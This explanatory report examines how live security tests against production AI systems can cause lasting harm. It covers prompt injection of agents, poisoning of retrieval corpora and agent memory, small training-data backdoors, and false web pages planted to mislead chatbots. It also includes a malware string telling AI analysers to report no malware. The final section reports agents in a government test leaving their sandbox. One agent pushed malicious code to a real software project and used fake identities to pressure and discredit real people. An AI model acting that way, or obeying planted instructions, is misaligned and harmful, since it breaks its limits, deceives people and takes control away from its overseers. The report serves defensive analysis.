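The software around a model is often easier to repair than the model. In 2025, researchers from the security company Zenity built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and used crafted emails to make it send out private data. Microsoft fixed the problem quickly, and according to MITRE, those prompts no longer work, but others may. By contrast, when Microsoft researchers showed that crafted text on the code-sharing site GitHub could make a version of Anthropic's Claude Code reveal secret keys, Anthropic stopped the tool from reading the files involved. That fix took six days, from 29 April to 5 May 2026. It blocked the route the researchers had found, however an attacker worded the text, but did not make the model better at ignoring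 malicious instructions.

The lack of a patch makes a live test's findings more dangerous if they leak. A bank can change a captured password in minutes, but if a pattern of payments that defeats its fraud model leaks, the bank may need weeks to retrain and check a new model, and the pattern may still partly work against it. The supplier may also have sold the same model to other banks, which then share the risk without having agreed to the test. The EU's ban on unauthorised disclosure of test results covers such a leak but cannot reverse it.

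Sinha and colleagues recommend allowing more time before disclosure and involving more of the affected parties. They also suggest recording the general weakness separately from each specific attack that exploits it. A bank that had dealt with split afternoon payments could then close that finding while keeping the wider risk of evasion on record.

### Tests and attacks on production models

Few published accounts describe a full red-team operation against a live model. In a review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, none of the 69 papers about conventional red teams mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. All 99 papers about AI red teams did, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, when testers normally agree on the rules.

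Microsoft's exercise against an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform, is an exception. According to MITRE, the exercise took place in 2020 and aimed to disrupt the service. The team researched the target model, entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and copied them out. It prepared adversarial examples offline, tested them on the production system through an exposed interface, and then replayed them to achieve its goal.

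Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reports a very similar Microsoft exercise, possibly the same one. The target model assigned each customer's program to a physical machine. The testers had a login and could read the training data, which they used to build what Microsoft researcher Hyrum Anderson called a "poor man's" replica of the model. They used the replica to find requests that would make the model overload one machine, then submitted those requests to the real service from a different account.

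The testers worked offline because they did not know what monitoring the live model had. This also kept the many failed attempts that such a search involves off the live system. But the replica could not limit the effect of the final step. According to Anderson, programs that used a lot of computing power would deny service to other programs on the same machine. A control team could have contained that effect by reserving a machine with no other users, as long as the model could still choose where to put the work.

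In 2019, researchers tested two commercial security products in a similar way. One team noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. The team sent many emails through the filter, trained a copy on the scores, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. Researchers at Skylight Cyber created a string of text that hid malicious files from Cylance's malware detector when added to the end of a file. Proofpoint could make its filter harder to copy by removing the scores from the headers. Cylance's problem was harder to contain, because any attacker who learned the string could use it.

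Attacks by real criminals are less common in the catalogue, and some fail. In 2022, Norton's researchers found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing-website detector. The logos fooled the model that looked for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged the sites. In June 2025, Check Point found prototype malware containing a message that told AI analysis tools to report no malware. The message didn't work on any of the models Check Point tried.

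In a 2026 test, Microsoft researchers found that a crafted hotel search could make an agent built with the company's Semantic Kernel software run code on its host computer. Their example used this access only to open the calculator, which, like a flag, proved that the attack worked without doing much else.

### When blocking the output is enough

Adversarial inputs are often harmless if the organisation stops the outputs from taking effect. If the bank's model scores the 50 payments and the payment system then discards them, no money moves. If the bank also keeps them out of its payment records, the pipeline has nothing to label. A researcher who scans a disguised file on an isolated computer affects nobody else, however the detector classifies it.

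The argument fails when someone blocks the obvious use of an output but overlooks another. The bank might stop the payments but still copy the scores to a log that the retraining pipeline reads. It might also send high scores to fraud investigators, who would work on invented cases while real ones waited. Blocking the payments also doesn't reduce the load on the service or erase what the testers have learned.

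In August 2025, researchers from Cybernews demonstrated such an overlooked use in Lenovo's customer support chatbot, Lena. They sent what looked like a product question but included instructions to reply with malicious web code. The chatbot complied, and the system saved its reply in the chat history. The researchers then asked for a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser ran the code and sent out a session cookie, a small file that can let its holder use someone else's login. Blocking the chatbot from taking actions would not have helped, because the code ran in the support agent's browser.

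CERT/CC notes that the impact of a wrong classification depends on the model's purpose and the systems it belongs to. The same query can therefore be recoverable in one system and not in another. The control team should identify every person and program that will read each output, including those that will read it only after the test ends.

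## Poisoning a live retrieval corpus

An adversarial input changes the result of the query that contains it, but a false document in a retrieval corpus can change the answer to every later question on its subject, no matter who asks.

Suppose customers of the invented bank have ten days to recall a mistaken transfer. A tester gains write access to the payments department's shared folder and adds a notice giving the deadline as two days. The ingestion job picks up the notice that night. The next morning, an employee asks the assistant about recalls, gets the wrong deadline and turns away a customer who still had a week to act.

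### Two conditions for a successful attack

The false notice causes an error only if two things happen. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called them the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The system must retrieve the planted text for the target question, and the language model must then give the attacker's answer. If *R*(*q*) is the set of texts that the system retrieves for a question *q*, *p* is the planted text and *a* is the attacker's answer, the attack succeeds when

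*p* ∈ *R*(*q*) and LLM(*q*, *R*(*q*)) = *a*

Over many questions, the success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer | retrieved)

If the system retrieves a poisoned text for half of the target questions, and the text sways the model in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for a quarter of the questions.

Experiments by Zou and colleagues show that neither condition is enough alone. They used Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions, with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. Planted texts that the system always retrieved but that contained no false answer produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts from another method, which the system never retrieved, did so 2% of the time.

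An attack designed to meet both conditions worked for 97 of 100 target questions, with five planted texts for each question. The attacker could not read the corpus, query the language model or inspect the retriever. The attack also worked for 99% and 91% of target questions on two other datasets, with corpora of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The GPT-4-generation models tested are now out of date, but the results confirm that a large corpus gives little protection.

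The number of planted texts helps explain the high rates. The system passed only five texts to the model for each question, and on average 4.8 of them were planted, so the model had almost nothing true to compare them with.

Plain false statements also worked well, even with nothing added to make retrieval more likely. They succeeded for 69% of the target questions on Natural Questions and all of those on the second dataset. A control team should not assume that a crude false document is safe.

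### From five planted texts to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five texts per question is unrealistic. They checked 50 questions from the same dataset and found that, for most, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts were relevant to the answer. Five planted texts would outnumber the genuine evidence, but planting that many takes more work and is easier to notice.

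Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. The text has to meet the same two conditions while competing with the genuine texts that the system retrieves alongside it. On three datasets, CorruptRAG succeeded more often than four earlier attacks.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes another attack that uses one document per question. In its experiments, planted documents could influence the answer without ranking first among the retrieved texts. But the experiments used small models and samples of each corpus, and the paper warns that its results are not measurements on the full collections of millions of documents.

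A single text is easier to delete than five, but its effects may be just as hard to contain. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of CorruptRAG whose false claim carries over to related questions the attacker did not target. At the bank, a false recall deadline might affect answers about fraud refunds, complaints or payments sent to the wrong account. The tester could not list every question it might affect beforehand, so the control team could not be sure the effects would stay in scope.

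A planted text can also do damage even if the model ignores its claim. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document resembling the question may displace legitimate evidence from the retrieved texts. If the bank's assistant passes five chunks to the model, one planted chunk pushes out the chunk that would have ranked fifth, which might contain the exception for business customers. Even a harmless document planted only to prove access could have this effect.

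### Why some attacks fail on realistic systems

The systems in the early experiments were simpler than those many firms run. They stored each text whole and passed the closest matches straight to the language model. A production system usually retrieves chunks, as the bank's does, and may also have a reranker, a second model that compares each retrieved chunk with the question and keeps only the best matches.

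Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack from *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 88% of the time in the simple system but only 13% of the time in the one with chunking and reranking. With the other five models, it succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time in the fuller system. Chunking often split the planted material into pieces that were less convincing separately, and the reranker ranked passages higher if they clearly answered the question.

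The improvement disappeared when the researchers designed an attack for the fuller system. With GPT-4o, the new attack succeeded 92% of the time on the same dataset and at least 69% of the time against each of four added defences.

Changing the search method had a similar effect in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested an attack that works only if the system retrieves two planted documents together. The corpus was 67,941 documents from a question-and-answer site about computer security. The system retrieved both planted documents in 38% of 50 attempts when it searched by embeddings alone, and in none when it also matched keywords. Attacks adapted to both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time. These figures cover only retrieval, so they do not show how often a model would have treated the documents as true.

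A red team that tries a well-known attack and sees it fail learns little about what a more careful attacker could do. *Confundo* (2026) found that document preprocessing weakened the existing attacks it examined, and warns that practitioners who rely on those attacks may develop a false sense of security.

Telling the language model to scrutinise retrieved text has produced contradictory results. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), this instruction cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tried a similar instruction on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with one planted passage per question. The share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on one dataset and from 42% to 55% on another. The two studies used differently worded instructions, different attacks and different models, so a bank would have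 to test its own combination.

The better result may also depend on the kind of question. *DisarmRAG* attributes the improvement to the model's ability to check a retrieved claim against its own knowledge. That can help with public facts, but much less with the bank's internal procedures, which the model probably did not learn in training.

Published tests also lag behind the models that firms can buy. Qwen3-Max, the newest of the six models that Nie and colleagues used, dates from 2025. Newer models may be better at spotting a suspicious document, but a plausible notice from the right department might contain nothing suspicious.

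### When an answer mentions a false claim but rejects it

Most of these studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's response. That method would count "some documents give a two-day deadline, but this appears to be wrong" as a success.

Dahal and Xiong took 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several texts, and planted one passage for each. The false answer appeared in 60 of the 100 responses. A second language model, used as a judge, classified only 35 as endorsing it and gave an uncertain verdict on another nine.

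The gap was wider for a system with TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them. The false answer still appeared in 60 responses, but the judge found that only 11 endorsed it. A bank that searched its logs for the false claim would have concluded that the defence had no effect.

Counting only endorsements could also understate the harm. If a response gives both deadlines, an employee in a hurry might read only the first half or choose the wrong deadline. Nobody in these experiments acted on the answers, so the results don't show how often a false claim would have led to a wrong decision.

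### From one document to 18 decisions

The bank's control team can estimate the number of wrong answers from the two conditions. Suppose the assistant retrieves the false notice for 0.5% of its 20,000 daily questions, and the model gives the false deadline in 60% of those cases. If the notice stays live for three days, the total is

20,000 × 0.005 × 0.60 × 3 = 180 wrong answers

That is 60 a day. If people act on 10% of them, the test leads to 18 wrong decisions. Deleting the notice prevents further answers based on it but doesn't reverse those 18 decisions.

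The time that the notice stays live matters as much as any of the percentages, and the control team has more influence over it. If questions arrive evenly around the clock, the expected totals are:

| Time live | Wrong answers | Decisions based on them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 1 |
| 3 days | 180 | 18 |
| 10 weeks | 4,200 | 420 |

The last row shows what could happen if the bank left the notice in place until the replay with the blue team, as the ECB's general advice on restoration would allow. But even a one-hour test is not certain to be harmless. With an average of 0.25 decisions an hour, and assuming that the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is

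1 − *e*^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

If the bank had obtained the 60% figure by searching answers for the false deadline, the true rate of endorsement could be much lower. At 35%, the rate Dahal and Xiong measured with a judge on HotpotQA, the three-day total would be 105 wrong answers and 10 or 11 decisions.

An average also doesn't show how serious each decision is. One employee might quote the wrong deadline in an internal email and correct it an hour later, while another might refuse a recall to a customer who sent €30,000 to the wrong account. The bank can still request the recall if it finds the mistake within the ten-day period, but if it takes two weeks to identify the customers, it will be too late for all of them.

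### What deleting the document misses

Deleting the notice from the shared folder removes only the copy the tester made. By then, the bank's systems and staff may have made other copies, in the forms listed below.

| What can remain | Why deleting the file misses it | Whether the bank can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | The index stores them separately from the file | Yes, by deleting the entries or rebuilding the index |
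| Replicas of the index | Each one may update on its own schedule | Yes, if it knows where they all are |
| Cached answers | The assistant can reuse them without searching the corpus | Yes, by clearing the cache |
| Summaries and other new documents | They have different names and may express the claim in different words | Only those it can find |
| Backups | They ran while the notice was live | Usually, though it may have to wait for them to expire |
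| Answers already given | People have read, forwarded or remembered them | No, it can only send corrections |
| Decisions based on the answers | They have already affected customers or other firms | It can reverse some and pay compensation for others |

Chunks are the simplest case, although one document can leave many of them. If a document is split into ten chunks and a bank keeps three copies of its index, the bank would have 30 entries to remove. Some ingestion jobs check for new files but not deleted ones, so the entries could remain indefinitely after the file is deleted.

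A false paragraph that a tester inserts in a genuine document can be harder to undo. Some systems use late chunking, which Nie and colleagues describe as processing the whole document before dividing it. Each chunk's embedding then reflects the surrounding text, so one false paragraph can slightly alter the embeddings of genuine paragraphs elsewhere in the document. The bank would have to remove the paragraph and then process the entire document again.

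A cache stores recent answers so the assistant doesn't have to generate the same one twice. In the bank example, the assistant retrieves the false notice for about 100 questions a day. If the cache handles 20 of those questions and 60% of its saved answers on the subject are wrong, it would give another 12 wrong answers on the first day after the notice is deleted.

New documents that repeat the false claim are harder to deal with, because they look like independent evidence for it. An employee might ask the assistant for a one-page guide to recalls and save it in the same shared folder, where the ingestion job would index it like any other file. The assistant could then cite the guide in support of the two-day deadline, and neither the guide's name nor its author would link it to the test.

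Other systems make such copies without an employee's help. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that malicious content can enter a knowledge graph or memory as well as a corpus, and persist across questions and sessions. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "recall" and "two days". Deleting the notice would leave the link in place unless the graph recorded which document the link came from.

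### Restoring a private corpus

A private corpus with a complete version history is the best setting for a live poisoning test, because the bank can restore its documents exactly without losing the legitimate changes staff made during the test.

Let *D*₀ be the corpus before the test, and *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ the changes that people and programs made afterwards, in order. If the tester made only change *e*ₖ, the bank wants the corpus that it would have had without that change:

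*D*₀ followed by *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ₊₁, …, *e*ₙ

Suppose employees edit 200 documents a day. Restoring the snapshot taken before a three-day test would remove the tester's notice, but it would also undo 600 legitimate edits. Deleting only the notice would keep those edits. This deletion is simpler than reversing the scrambled programs in Rowe's military example, because adding one document to a folder does not alter the others, and the bank doesn't have to undo later changes first.

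The method fails if a later edit depended on the tester's change. The employee's one-page guide appears in the version history as a legitimate edit, and so would a letter template that copied the two-day deadline. The bank would have to find these documents by their content, which gets harder each day the notice is live.

Besides changes to the shared folder, the version history also has to record which version of each document produced which index entries, and which embedding model the bank used. If the bank changed embedding models during the test, it could not meaningfully compare the restored entries with new questions, so it would have to process the restored documents with the new model.

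### An invented disease on the public web

Nobody can revert the public web to an earlier version to remove a false claim from everyone's systems. Two public demonstrations show what happens to a claim after someone plants it on the web.

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into language models. Her team described the condition in blog posts in March, then put two fake papers on a preprint server, a site where researchers publish studies before peer review.

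In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström described consulting doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The fake papers also contained obvious clues, including thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and, in one paper, a statement that the entire paper was made up.

The clues did not stop chatbots from repeating the claim. Microsoft's Copilot was already describing bixonimania as a real condition on 13 April 2024, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini ou Perplexity, ces IA ont toutes été piégées*. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first paper to 26 April, so the earlier blog posts must have been enough to mislead Copilot. Osmanovic Thunström had been thinking mainly of training data, but a few weeks is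 little time to train and release a new model. Copilot more likely found the posts through a live web search, much as a RAG system finds a document in its corpus.

People repeated the claim too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around their eyes, cited one of the fake papers. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus in November 2024. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

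Correction was slow. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the preprint server has taken down both fake papers. Cureus withdrew the study on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, as the reason and records that the study's authors disagree with the decision. According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, the journal acted only after Nature contacted it while preparing an article about the experiment.

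The chatbots' answers changed at different times. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* recounts that in March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was probably made up, but a few days later described it as real. Perplexity was still calling it an emerging condition that month. About a month after Nature published its article in April, the Hindustan Times columnist asked ChatGPT again, and it no longer recognised the word as a standard medical term. We can't tell from one answer whether the false text had gone from ChatGPT's sources or ChatGPT had become better at ignoring it.

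Nobody knows how many people received the false diagnosis or acted on it. The number may be small, because when Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot listed real conditions first and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. The experiment still affected the public enough to be listed in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an outcome a bank would want to avoid for its own security test.

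### A journalist's false web page

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried something similar by publishing a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. The real colleagues on the list had given permission. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

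Futurism reports that the attack did not fool Anthropic's Claude, and that some of the other chatbots' answers mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that the page was not satire, after which the chatbots seemed to accept its claims more readily.

Germain's page was easy to retrieve because of its subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* observes that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the page had almost no competition. A private corpus can have similar gaps. If the bank has 40 documents about recalling transfers but none about recalling payments to a newly opened overseas branch, little in the corpus would contradict a single false notice about that branch.

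After the false claim was established, Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page that ranked her first, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain. He thinks the main reason was his own BBC article, which repeated the details of the false ranking while explaining that it was untrue. An organisation that publishes a correction may therefore give search systems another page that contains the false claim.

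At least one system appears to have picked up the correction within weeks. On 25 February, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described Germain's page as deliberately fake. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single anonymous comment.

Germain had planted a second false claim, about traffic police who were expert hula-hoopers. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI summary named two of the officers Germain had invented. He had already publicly explained the hot-dog page by then, but the summary still included this other false claim from the same website.

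### Copies that outlast an official correction

Both demonstrations involved unusual claims and attracted publicity, which probably made the claims easier to correct. Retracted scientific papers are better evidence of what happens to ordinary errors, because journals mark them publicly and in a standard way.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of academic papers used to train language models. For 115 (79%) of the 145 retracted health and biology papers sampled from peS2o, the collection contained no mention of the retraction. A model trained on it could learn the withdrawn result without ever encountering the correction.

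The paper also examined later citations through OpenAlex, a public index of research. Of 397 retracted papers, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Such a citation can be legitimate, for example if the later work discusses the error. But none of 24 citations that the study confirmed mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

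If the bank's assistant searches the public web as well as the internal corpus, a tester could publish a false page about the bank's recall deadline, check whether the assistant retrieved it and take it down an hour later. During that hour, a search engine, an archive or another company's assistant could copy the page. Their operators would not have agreed to the test, and the bank would have no list of the copies and no right to delete them.

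## Changes to agent memory, training data and outside systems

A tester who puts a false page on the public web cannot list everyone who copies it. A bank can face the same problem in its own systems if an agent saves a tester's text in its memory or a retraining pipeline trains a new model on it. An agent can also cause lasting effects without storing anything by sending a message or payment to someone outside the bank.

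### How an agent saves and recalls a planted entry

Suppose the invented bank also has an agent that handles suppliers' invoices. It reads incoming email, compares each invoice with the contract and prepares a payment for an employee to approve. It stores facts in memory, such as that one supplier always bills in dollars, so that employees don't have to repeat them.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit such a memory with an email falsely stating that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the statement as a user preference and leak every later invoice, long after the model can no longer see the email.

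The software updates the memory after each session and searches it before the next one:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, *τ*ₜ is the record of that session, *x*ₜ₊₁ is the next request and *c*ₜ₊₁ is the set of entries fetched for it. The attacker only has to influence *τ*ₜ, and one email in the agent's inbox can do that. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker plants a memory entry only by asking the agent questions.

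The update *U* varies between products: some extract short facts, some rewrite a set of linked notes and others build a graph. The saved entry may differ from the text that the tester planted. Yang and colleagues sort planted entries into exact copies, reworded versions and fragments. A bank that searched its agent's memory for the tester's exact sentence would find the exact copies but could miss the rest.

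### Experiments on memory poisoning

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code could make assistants save false memories about their users. The tests used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted much better, with only 15 successful attacks across the 200 pairs that aimed to change an agent's actions.

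The attack works only if the entry is saved and the assistant then retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. In one set-up, where a separate program managed the memory, all three steps succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour, and in up to 66% of tests in which an agent had a task close to the attacker's goal.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems on 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions. They planted one piece of text in one tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Rewriting the planted text to suit each memory system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%.

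They also used two measures of success that a control team could easily confuse. The first is the share of runs in which the attack worked at least once after the session where they planted the text. The second is the share of all later tasks that the attack affected. If 8 out of 10 runs each have one affected task among 20 later ones, the first figure is 80% and the second is 4%. The first shows whether the bank would have anything to repair, and the second shows how much.

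Normal behaviour after the test is weak evidence that an agent's memory is clean. *MemPoison* (2026) describes entries that stay dormant until a later request contains a particular trigger. Filters may also miss such entries when the agent saves them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) only partly cover memory poisoning. It also found that saving and recalling more information, which helps agents with long tasks, gives attackers more opportunities.

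### How one entry becomes several

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence from propagation. Persistence occurs when the agent retrieves an entry that the software wrote or altered during the attack session. Propagation occurs when, in a later session, the software writes a new entry containing the planted claim or rewrites a harmless entry to include it. For example, the invoice agent might forward an invoice because of the false preference, and its software might then save "forwarded the June invoice to the usual address". Deleting the original entry would not remove the new one.

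A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the agent recalls each tainted entry in two sessions a day, and 30% of those sessions create another tainted entry. If every copy behaves like the original, the number of entries after *d* days is

(1 + 2 × 0.3)ᵈ = 1.6ᵈ

There would be about ten entries after five days and about 110 after ten. These numbers are probably too high, because one session might recall several copies but create only one new copy. Even so, a tester who deletes the original after five days might leave most of the tainted entries behind.

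The benchmark could understate how much planted claims spread in some products. It leaves recalled memories out of the record that the software saves after each session, so a planted claim can spread only through the agent's own actions, replies and new observations. A product that saved the whole prompt would probably copy old entries more often.

### When a bank can restore an agent's memory

Memory is still easier to restore than many other AI components, because it is a database that the bank can copy before a test and compare with the copy afterwards. Yang and colleagues identify the original planted entries by comparing the memory before and after the session. If the agent has a separate memory for each user and the testers use their own account, the bank can delete that account's entire memory without losing anyone's real work.

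The case is weaker for a memory that employees share. Restoring the copy would also delete every legitimate entry the agent had saved since then, much as restoring an old snapshot of the corpus would delete employees' edits. The bank could delete only the tainted entries if the software recorded which earlier entries the agent had recalled before writing each new one. Without that record, someone would have to judge each entry by its meaning.

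Pulipaka and colleagues note that some systems write to memory in a separate process that runs after the conversation, so a tester could check the memory, find nothing, and leave before the entry appears. Restoring the memory also does not retrieve invoices that the agent has already forwarded.

### Why deleting a record does not repair a trained model

An employee can open and read a memory entry, but a trained model does not usually store each training record in a separate place. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time, and every record affects many of the same weights.

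A model with a single weight *θ* shows why the bank cannot simply subtract a bad record. Suppose *θ* starts at 0 and each record *y* moves it halfway towards *y*:

*θ* ← *θ* + 0.5(*y* − *θ*)

A poisoned record of 10 moves the weight from 0 to 5, and a genuine record of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Without the poison, the genuine record would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. Subtracting the 5 that the poisoned record added gives −1.5 instead of 1, because the poison also changed the effect of the genuine record.

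Deleting the poisoned record from the dataset leaves the weight at 3.5. The bank can correct it by restoring the saved value of 0 and retraining on the genuine record alone. Real models may have millions or billions of weights and train on each record many times, but the same method works if the bank has kept the starting weights and all the genuine data.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid that work. If *A*(*D*) is the model trained on a dataset *D*, and *z* is the record to remove, the aim is to find a cheaper procedure *V* such that

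*V*(*A*(*D*), *z*) ≈ *A*(*D* without *z*)

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large amount of computing. The researchers also knew which records they had poisoned, which a bank might not know.

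A more reliable approach has to be set up before the test. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' predictions. To remove a record, the owner retrains only the model that was trained on it. If the bank split 1 million payments into ten parts, it would retrain on about 100,000 of them to remove one.

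That saving disappears if the test records are spread across the parts. If 50 test payments are assigned at random, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the bank would almost certainly have to retrain nearly all ten models. It would do better to put every test payment in the same part.

### How little poisoned data may be enough

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that a few records in a huge dataset can affect a language model, a risk that a control team might overlook. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

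About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

The result does not give a threshold for a fraud model, which is much smaller and learns from payment records. The study taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and did not settle whether the same number of documents could teach something more complicated. It does weaken the argument that poisoned data is safe if it makes up only a small percentage of the training set. A model with a hidden trigger can behave normally on ordinary inputs, so it could easily pass the accuracy check in a retraining pipeline.

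Poisoned data can also reach models that belong to other organisations. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes a 2020 case involving VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share information about them. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had uploaded many altered versions of a single sample in a short time. Security products classified these files as part of that family, even though many would not run.

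According to MITRE, the uploads poisoned the data used to recognise that family. Removing them from VirusTotal would not have removed them from datasets that security companies had already collected, or from models trained on those datasets. A red team that uploaded its own altered files to such a service would have the same problem, and would be affecting companies that had not agreed to the test.

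### When the bank can return to an earlier model

The bank can remove the poison's effect on future scores by returning to a model it saved before the bad records entered training. Suppose it retrains its fraud model on the first of every month, and a tester's records enter the data on 10 March. The March model never used them, but the April and May models are suspect. If the bank discovers the problem on 20 May, it can put the March model back into service within minutes.

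That model would be 80 days old and would not have been trained on fraud patterns that appeared after 1 March. The bank might therefore use it only until it had trained a clean replacement. It would also have to remove the records from the training data, or the June model would learn from them again. If each month's training started from the previous month's weights, the bank would have to restart from the March weights as well.

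The problem is harder when the poisoned model helps create its own training data. Suppose the April model releases some fraudulent payments that the March model would have held, and the customers do not notice. The pipeline labels those payments as legitimate and uses them to train the May model. Because no tester made these payments, they do not appear in the red team's log. The bank can look for them by rescoring April's payments with the March model and investigating the differences.

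A fraud model is still one of the easier models to recover. It usually costs little to train, the bank owns the data, and labels come with payment numbers and dates. A control team could reasonably call a poisoning test on such a model recoverable if the pipeline could not deploy the poisoned version. This reasoning would not apply to a language model trained by an outside company, because the bank could not inspect the training data or order a new version.

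### What a tool call can change outside the bank

A tool call, meaning a model's request to use a tool, runs with the agent's permissions. If the tool is an email program, an email it sends looks to the recipient like any other message from the bank.

Some calls only read information, and others change a record that the bank can restore. If a call reaches another organisation, the bank can usually only ask that organisation for help to reverse the effects.

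| What the agent does | How someone could reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a draft payment | The bank deletes the draft | Nothing, if nobody approved it first |
| Emails a supplier | The bank sends a correction and asks the supplier to delete the message | The supplier has read it, forwarded it or acted on it |
| Transfers money to another bank | The bank asks for the money back | The payee may already have spent it |
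| Proposes a change to someone else's software | The project or its hosting service removes the proposal | Volunteers have spent time on it, and some may have run the code |
| Publishes a software package | The hosting service removes the package | Other computers have already installed it |

Many tool calls take effect only after a delay. This is the best argument for treating them as recoverable, but the delay helps only if someone who knows about the test can step in during it. An email system, for example, could hold messages for ten minutes. The invoice agent only prepares payments, and the bank can cancel a prepared payment completely until an employee approves it. But that employee does not know about the test and may approve a false payment in seconds.

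The bank can also restrict tools to recipients it controls, such as test mailboxes and test accounts. This works well when the software enforces the restriction. Letting the agent contact anyone on the internet is much riskier, as a government test in Britain showed in 2026.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026

AISI, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, ran an exercise 122 times with seven models to test whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in ten runs, an agent went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

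In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent used another false account to try to discredit the student.

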